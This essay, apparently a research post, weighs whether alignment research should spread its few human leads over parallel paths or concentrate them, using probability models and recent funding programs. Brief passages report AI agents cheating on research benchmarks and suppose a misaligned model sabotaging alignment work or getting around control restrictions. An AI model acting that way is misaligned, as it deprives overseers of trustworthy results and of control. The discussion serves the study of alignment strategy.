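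The employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought automation was making experienced people more valuable. Senior engineers noticed when AI-written code was badly designed and told the system how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. Mistakes in research can be harder to catch than mistakes in software, because bad code eventually causes trouble, while a badly designed experiment can produce a plausible result that nobody questions.

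The same employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Hiring fewer juniors could save money now but worsen the shortage of leads later, because leads usually start in junior jobs. If one in ten trainees becomes a lead after three years, reducing the number of people each lead trains at a time from three to one slows growth in the number of leads from about 10% a year to 3%.

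AI agents can take over some of mentors' work. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at several of the sessions where its teams help researchers fix broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. A mentor who spends less time on broken code may be able to supervise another junior researcher well, or talk with their current ones about which questions to research.

### What would a second path cost?

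Suppose a research path has six leads and 30 contributors, and AI agents take over the work of 20 contributors. The path now needs 16 people instead of 36, so adding a second path costs much less in salaries. But the second path would still need six more leads, and if the field doesn't have them, the savings won't make it possible.

Agents could help indirectly by letting each lead get more done. In the earlier model, dividing six leads between two paths lowered the chance of success because setting up each path took two leads' work. In the next table, setup takes the same amount of work, but every lead is more productive.

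| Output per lead | One path of six | Two paths of three |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Twice as much | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Three times as much | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Dividing the leads becomes worthwhile once each gets about 2.7 times as much done. That may be hard to reach if agents only carry out experiments. Suppose a lead spends half their research time choosing questions and judging results, and agents do the other half instantly. The lead would then get twice as much done, minus the time spent checking the agents' work. Agents that also took over most of the set-up work could make division worthwhile sooner.

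If agents could also supply the judgment, a program could keep its six leads on the first path and staff a second with AI. If the second path were as good as the one led by humans and independent of it, the chance of success would rise from 35% to 58%. The program would pay mostly for computing power, so adding a path would be much more like paying for a second wartime factory.

The evidence up to December 2026 fits the first of these situations better. AI can do much of a contributor's work and, when someone has defined the problem and how to score results, some of a lead's. No one has yet shown that it can choose a new alignment direction and manage it well without supervision. A second research path therefore costs less than it used to but still needs human leads.

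AI systems' ability to replace research leads could change quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the efficiency of the best models on their tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, quoted in Zvi's newsletter *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Zvi's *AI #195* lists several models released by late November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which none of these studies tested. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while someone who started three years of training as a lead today would finish in late 2029.

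### One model on several paths

Even very capable AI leads might not make the paths independent. Two copies of a model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. The earlier arithmetic for paths with a shared premise applies here too. If there is a 20% chance that a model has a mistaken belief that ruins every path it leads, and each path otherwise has a 62.5% chance of success, adding more paths soon stops helping:

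| Number of paths | Independent paths | Paths that share the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |

The chance of success can't exceed 80%, however many paths the model leads. After ten such paths, an eleventh would add almost nothing, but an independent path led by people, with a 50% chance of success, would raise the total from 80% to 90%. Plentiful AI leads could therefore make a human lead with a different view of the problem more valuable to the program. But a human-led path can share the error if it relies on the same model to design its experiments or check its results.

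Agents tend to choose similar approaches. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used versions of one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Kanke found that models from different companies can converge as well. For one of the seven papers, the four larger models (two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI) all began with the same check of an argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or as a team.

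This agreement doesn't prove that Chen and colleagues' agents share errors. The agents read the same literature survey and could see each other's results, so some convergence was to be expected, and a method may be popular because it works. Human researchers also follow fashions. Still, 98% agreement leaves little protection against the popular method turning out to be wrong, which is what redundancy is meant to provide.

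It may be possible to make agents disagree more. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods an AI judge considered novel enough, the agents found more original ones that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent to adopt a distinct research taste and keep it after a failed experiment. Using models from different companies could also help, since OpenAI's two larger models proposed non-obvious experiments far more often than Anthropic's in Kanke's study.

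Shared errors are most dangerous when the same model also checks the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Researchers might then wrongly believe the first path had succeeded and shut down the backup path, so having a backup would be of little use.

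Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to do the research, approve the code and confirm suspected cheating. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of their reported methods came from those attempts. But a weakness that Opus 4.8 can't detect in its own work could have gone unnoticed at all three stages. The hidden benchmark gave some protection because it measured behavior directly, which is difficult in research without a reliable score.

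A misaligned model could also deliberately undermine alignment research on every path it staffed. Larger teams of agents may add to this risk, since Anthropic has found that teams of agents working toward a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. A program that staffs its second path with AI therefore has good reason to use a different model from the one on the first path, and to have people or a third model check the results of both.

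## Should alignment research spread over more paths or concentrate on fewer?

AI agents can do much of the work on a research path but can't yet lead one, so the field still has to decide how to spread its human research leads. It can open more paths with a few leads on each, or put more leads on the paths that look best. A new path adds redundancy only if it could deliver a result the program needs when the existing path to that result fails. A field can therefore have dozens of research agendas and still have only one path to each result it needs.

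### Reasons to spread out

Kidd's 2023 memo gives five reasons for doing more alignment research in parallel:

- Advanced AI may arrive before the existing teams can work through the problem one step at a time.
- The field should pursue agendas that would fail for different reasons.
- Alignment has no settled paradigm, so it needs more plans, especially for the worst cases.
- New funders want knowledgeable people to run organizations, and they may choose worse ones if no good candidates are available.
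- Organizations lose focus when they outgrow their research managers, so they should stay small.

Only the points about different failures and the missing paradigm are reasons to want people with different ideas. Several teams pursuing the same agenda would satisfy the other three. The deadline is a reason to start every path now, but it also leaves less time to train people to lead them.

The portfolio argument predates the memo. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, proposed spreading research across different assumptions. Researchers who assume that future AI systems will resemble current ones tend to experiment on today's systems, while those who doubt it tend to derive safety properties from first principles or look for other designs. Researchers also disagree about whether to specify what a system should value or have it learn from data, and whether to build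 it as a single whole or from separately trained parts that can check each other. Krakovna thought too few people were working on systems made of separate parts.

By Krakovna's standard, a direction is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that others have left out. She defended MIRI's controversial research on this ground. The standard is a good guide to where the first research lead should go, but it doesn't settle how many should follow. People also disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. Krakovna also mentioned the idea of screening proposals for quality and then holding a lottery among those that pass. That would at least keep a funder from deciding every grant based on their favorite assumptions.

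AE Studio, a software consultancy that spends some of its profits on alignment research, argued in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (2023) that the field has explored only a small part of the range of plausible ideas. It concluded that researchers should try many unusual ones, even though most will probably fail. One of its projects, which draws on empathy research, trains a model to represent itself and others more similarly, in the hope that this makes deception less likely.

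A neglected idea can be worth some of a lead's time even if good researchers have passed over it because they think it is unlikely to work. If another lead would raise a crowded path's chance of success by only half a percentage point, a neglected idea with roughly a 1 in 200 chance of working is just as good a use of that person's time.

Spreading out also raises the risk that someone leading a project makes a serious mistake. Kidd warned that much of the alignment research people could start right away is "dual-use", meaning that it might also help make AI more capable or dangerous. Whoever directs such work has to weigh complicated tradeoffs, and more paths mean more people weighing them separately. If ten leads each have an independent 5% chance of seriously misjudging these tradeoffs, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%.

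### Reasons to concentrate

If a path needs several leads before it makes progress, a field with few leads should open fewer paths. Concentration also avoids repeated work, such as ten small groups each writing their own software for running experiments. OSRD kept radar research in one laboratory partly for efficiency.

The largest recent effort to concentrate alignment research is Resolution, which began in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It combines theory with automated research and argues that this requires a large organization with a lot of computing power, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It believes theory can help identify promising directions for automated research, which would address one of the main weaknesses of AI agents.

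Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving includes a base amount of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient's chief executive called it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is roughly as large as everything Coefficient's technical team granted in 2025.

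Resolution plans to make several research bets, so it may contain more than one path. But the same leadership will divide the money among those bets, and Coefficient is the only funder so far. Resolution has also merged with Timaeus, which had its own research direction. The combined group may well get more done, but if its members come to share one strategy, the field will have one fewer separately led attempt. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the grant on to alignment researchers elsewhere.

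Another argument for concentration is that good researchers sometimes reach the same problem independently. The alignment researcher John Wentworth once said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had started from very different directions and ended up on basically the same problem, which is what abstraction is and where people's concepts come from. A reader took this as a reason for such researchers to keep working on it rather than switch for the sake of variety.

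Researchers' agreement on which problem to work on is stronger evidence if they chose it independently. Suppose a problem has a 20% chance of being the right one to work on. A good researcher has a 50% chance of choosing it if it is right and a 20% chance if it isn't. If three researchers choose it independently, the chance that it is right rises to 80%. If two of them just followed the third, it rises only to 38%. For researchers who read each other's work, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

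Agreement about which problem to work on, even when it is fully independent, is a good reason to move research leads away from other problems, but not a reason for everyone to adopt the same method. Three people who work on one problem by different methods are close to ideal redundancy, because any of them might find the answer the others need.

### Which agendas can replace each other?

Two agendas are substitutes if either could deliver the result the program needs. They are complements if each makes the other more useful but neither can replace the other. If a program needs both agendas to succeed, and each has an independent 50% chance, the program has a 25% chance of success. Someone who mistakes the agendas for substitutes would estimate 75%.

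Debate and AI-assisted rating, in which one model helps a person judge another's answer, are substitutes because either might give the system the right reward when a task is too hard for people to judge alone. But both replace the hard judgment with one that is supposed to be easy enough for a person. If people get that judgment wrong too, perhaps because models have learned what persuades them, both methods fail.

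Debate and interpretability are mostly complements, because debate is a way to train a model and interpretability is a way to examine one. A judge could use interpretability results as evidence in a debate, but knowing what happens inside a model doesn't by itself provide a way to train a better one. The two methods are closer to substitutes when the goal is narrower, such as catching a model in a lie.

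Alignment and control can temporarily substitute for each other. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment as designing systems that don't attempt harmful actions, and control as preventing those actions even when systems attempt them. Control methods include restricting what a system can do and using other models to monitor it. If alignment fails in the first dangerous systems, control might still prevent a catastrophe, and it would tend to fail for different reasons. Control is unlikely to work as a permanent backup, because a much more capable system may find ways around the restrictions.

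Scientist AI, a project of the nonprofit LawZero, is harder to classify. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. LawZero trains the checker to act as little like an agent as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone. The system could replace methods for aligning agents if companies were willing to use it instead of AI agents. If they build agents anyway, it could only help supervise them, which would make it a complement to those methods. It also seems to share a premise with debate, since both work much better if checking an answer is easier than producing one.

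People in the field disagree about how similar alignment research agendas are. One critic argued that the groups founded after MIRI, such as Redwood and Anthropic, differ from MIRI but resemble each other, because they all build on current machine learning and on ideas close to Christiano's. A reader replied that MIRI's theoretical work and Anthropic's interpretability research are very different. The critic partly conceded but maintained that most of the other groups were correlated. Both could be right, because the reader was comparing Anthropic with MIRI, while the critic was comparing the newer groups with each other.

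MATS and one of its critics had a related argument in 2023. The critic pointed out that leading AI companies planned to use language models to do new alignment research, and said that if this worked, it would overtake most of the other agendas MATS supported. The critic still wanted to keep some of them going, because AI might fail to speed up some areas of research and people would need the skill to find flaws in the AI's work. On this view, MATS should train more people to evaluate research and fewer to produce it.

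MATS replied that it supported a diverse portfolio of agendas that might pay off in different circumstances. It added that the agendas helped each other, since interpretability research, for example, might lead to better ways of using AI to audit a model's internal workings. It doubted that producers and evaluators were so different, since two AI systems that produce research could attack each other's work.

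An agenda can be defended as a hedge, which is useful when automated research fails, or as a complement, which helps other agendas succeed. Interpretability could be either, but a program that relies on it to audit the models doing its research can't also count that work as its hedge. The critic's advice about evaluators looks rather good three years later, now that agents produce studies faster than people can judge them.

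### Do mentors open new paths or extend their own?

Fellows usually begin by working on their mentor's ideas. SPAR, a program that pairs newcomers with mentors, listed 137 research projects for spring 2026, some on subjects other than alignment. One project aimed to use a model's internal signals to detect and stop deception, and its description specified which part applicants would work on. This is a sensible way to start, since a newcomer with a few months is unlikely to finish anything without a well-defined question. But most such projects add a contributor to an existing path, at least at first.

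A program can also have fewer people leading its agendas than the number of agendas suggests. In the 2023 exchange, MATS listed 14 lines of research in five groups. Four people appeared on the list twice, including Evan Hubinger, who was listed for demonstrations of deception and for building safer predictive models. If one of those four had left, two agendas could have stopped at once.

Some fellows do break away from their mentors' agendas. The criticisms of those agendas that Kidd found useful concerned three theoretical approaches: shard theory, natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism. He also recommended exercises in which one person builds a plan and another tries to break it. Several MATS alumni later started their own research directions, so mentorship can produce new paths, though probably well after the fellowship ends.

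The best evidence about how a dominant researcher affects a field comes from biology. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared fields in which one of 452 eminent life scientists had died while still active with similar fields whose stars had lived. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field. Everyone else published about 8% more, which made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. Many of the new contributors came from outside the field and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

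The collaborators' work in the field shrank when they lost the star, so they were not much of a backup. Outsiders with different ideas had apparently stayed away while the star was alive. They also entered less readily when the star's circle was close-knit or had influence over journals and grants.

Alignment is a younger and much smaller field than those in the study, and it may not have many experienced outsiders waiting to enter. The study also gives no reason to think alignment would do better without its best-known leads, since total output only returned to roughly its earlier level. But it does suggest that someone who wants a second path should look beyond the first lead's former students. If a funder asks leading researchers to recommend new leads, the researchers will mostly name people they have trained or worked with.

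### How the Alignment Project divided its money

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is one of the largest attempts to spread alignment research over many teams. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first grants. The institute says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The winning projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

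Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. Resolution's grant would pay for about 265 projects of that size, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million ($7.5 million).

The projects come from fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The institute described three of them in detail:

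| Team | What it is working on | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | AI that tracks how trustworthy its sources are and separates proposing hypotheses from checking them | Building a capable system that doesn't act as an agent |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | The economics of incentives and information, including what an AI system should remember or forget | Setting rules for systems that people already use |
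| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | A training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution | Predicting and steering what training will produce |

None of the three projects could easily replace another. Silverstein and Ganguli's method might make LawZero's system easier to train, but it wouldn't be a substitute if LawZero's design turned out to be unsafe. But the institute chose these examples to show the range of the portfolio, so some of the other 57 projects may overlap more.

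The announcement doesn't describe any grant as a deliberate second attempt at another team's goal. Reviewers assessed the initial proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. A proposal to pursue a goal that another team was already pursuing might well lose points for innovation, even if the field most needed a second attempt. A funder that wanted redundancy would have to ask for it, perhaps by inviting two teams with different assumptions to pursue the same stated result without seeing each other's plans until an agreed date.

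Some overlap may have arisen anyway. UK AISI said it deliberately chose areas that it thought the safety community underrated, but acknowledged that many of its alignment questions concerned debate and other ways of supervising very capable systems because its own researchers had worked on those. If several teams answered the most detailed questions, debate would be the area most likely to have backups.

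An earlier round of grants from Open Philanthropy came closer to funding separate teams in one area. It divided about $15.7 million by research direction, and five recipients, each at a different university, worked on interpretability. That gave interpretability five possible leads, but they could back each other up only if they were pursuing the same result. One of the five, Ganguli, received grants from both funders, so adding up the two funders' grants to count leads would count him twice.

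OpenAI's reasons for contributing to an independent alignment research fund resemble the case for decorrelated paths. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working as AI advances. OpenAI also said its money would not influence which projects were chosen. Without that separation, a company could favor outside research that shares its assumptions.

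The government expected a second round, but the institute later said, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. Members of the team that ran the Alignment Project helped found Resolution, though it is unclear whether this affected the decision. Spreading money over 60 teams takes people who can judge research, and a large new organization wants to hire the same people.

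### Hedges that need few leads

A full second path for every required part is out of reach for a field with so few leads. Cheaper hedges cover only some of the ways a first path can fail:

| Hedge | What it takes from research leads | What it can protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | One person for some months | The main idea being wrong |
| Shared adviser | A few hours a month per project | Avoidable mistakes on a new path |
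| Replication by contributors | Occasional supervision | The first path only seeming to work |
| Lead from another discipline | Time to explain the problem | Assumptions that most of the field shares |

A short trial saves leads' time only if it separates good ideas from bad ones well enough. Suppose leads try 20 new ideas, two of which are good, and each takes three years to pursue fully. Pursuing all 20 takes 60 years of leads' time, or 30 for each good idea. Suppose instead that each idea first gets a six-month trial, which half of the good ideas and a fifth of the bad ones pass. The trials take ten years and let through one good idea and between three and four bad ones. Finishing those brings the total to about 21 years for one good idea, which is less than 30, but the program loses the other good idea. If half of the bad ideas also pass, the total rises to 35 years for one good idea,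 more than the 30 needed without trials.

A stopping date therefore needs a good test. One proposal for spending the field's new money is to agree on criteria when a grant begins and review the results after 6 to 12 months. The criteria should test the idea itself. Resolution's extra $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, which is a reasonable way to control growth but doesn't test whether its approach works.

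Failed trials are also more useful if somebody writes them up. A critic of MIRI complained that outsiders knew too little about what it had tried or why it had failed, so they couldn't check its conclusions or avoid its mistakes. Resolution seems to take this seriously, since its advertisement for an operational co-founder, according to Astral Codex Ten, includes a question about how to sustain a culture that celebrates negative results.

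Sharing advisers takes little time. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 teams got an hour of advice every two weeks, that would take 30 hours a week, less than one full-time job. UK AISI offered grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, which Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* describes as ongoing academic mentorship. But sharing advisers could give all 60 teams the same blind spot. UK AISI lists seven outside advisers for the project, and two of them praise approaches that seek provable guarantees. The others include a psychologist and the head of Redwood Research, so the group has some variety, but the project would benefit more from it if different people advised different teams.

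Contributors can repeat an important experiment without having a research direction of their own. Suppose a program receives 100 claims of success and 30 are wrong. If replication exposes 20 of the wrong claims and confirms all of the right ones, the error rate among the remaining claims falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80). This could keep a program from closing its backup path too early, though replication can't supply another idea if the first one fails. The contributors should write their own code and, if possible, use a different test, because repeating an experiment with the original benchmark will repeat the benchmark's flaws.

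Recruiting established researchers from other disciplines comes closest to adding a real path. Economists such as Bergemann and Morris already know how to choose questions and lead projects, and hiring them takes nobody away from debate or interpretability. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by discipline to attract such researchers, and suggests that readers go straight to their own subject. Somebody still has to explain which results alignment needs and notice when a project drifts away from them. Economists will also prefer the parts of the problem that suit economics. If nobody has tried those parts, their work will widen the field's coverage without giving any existing path a backup.
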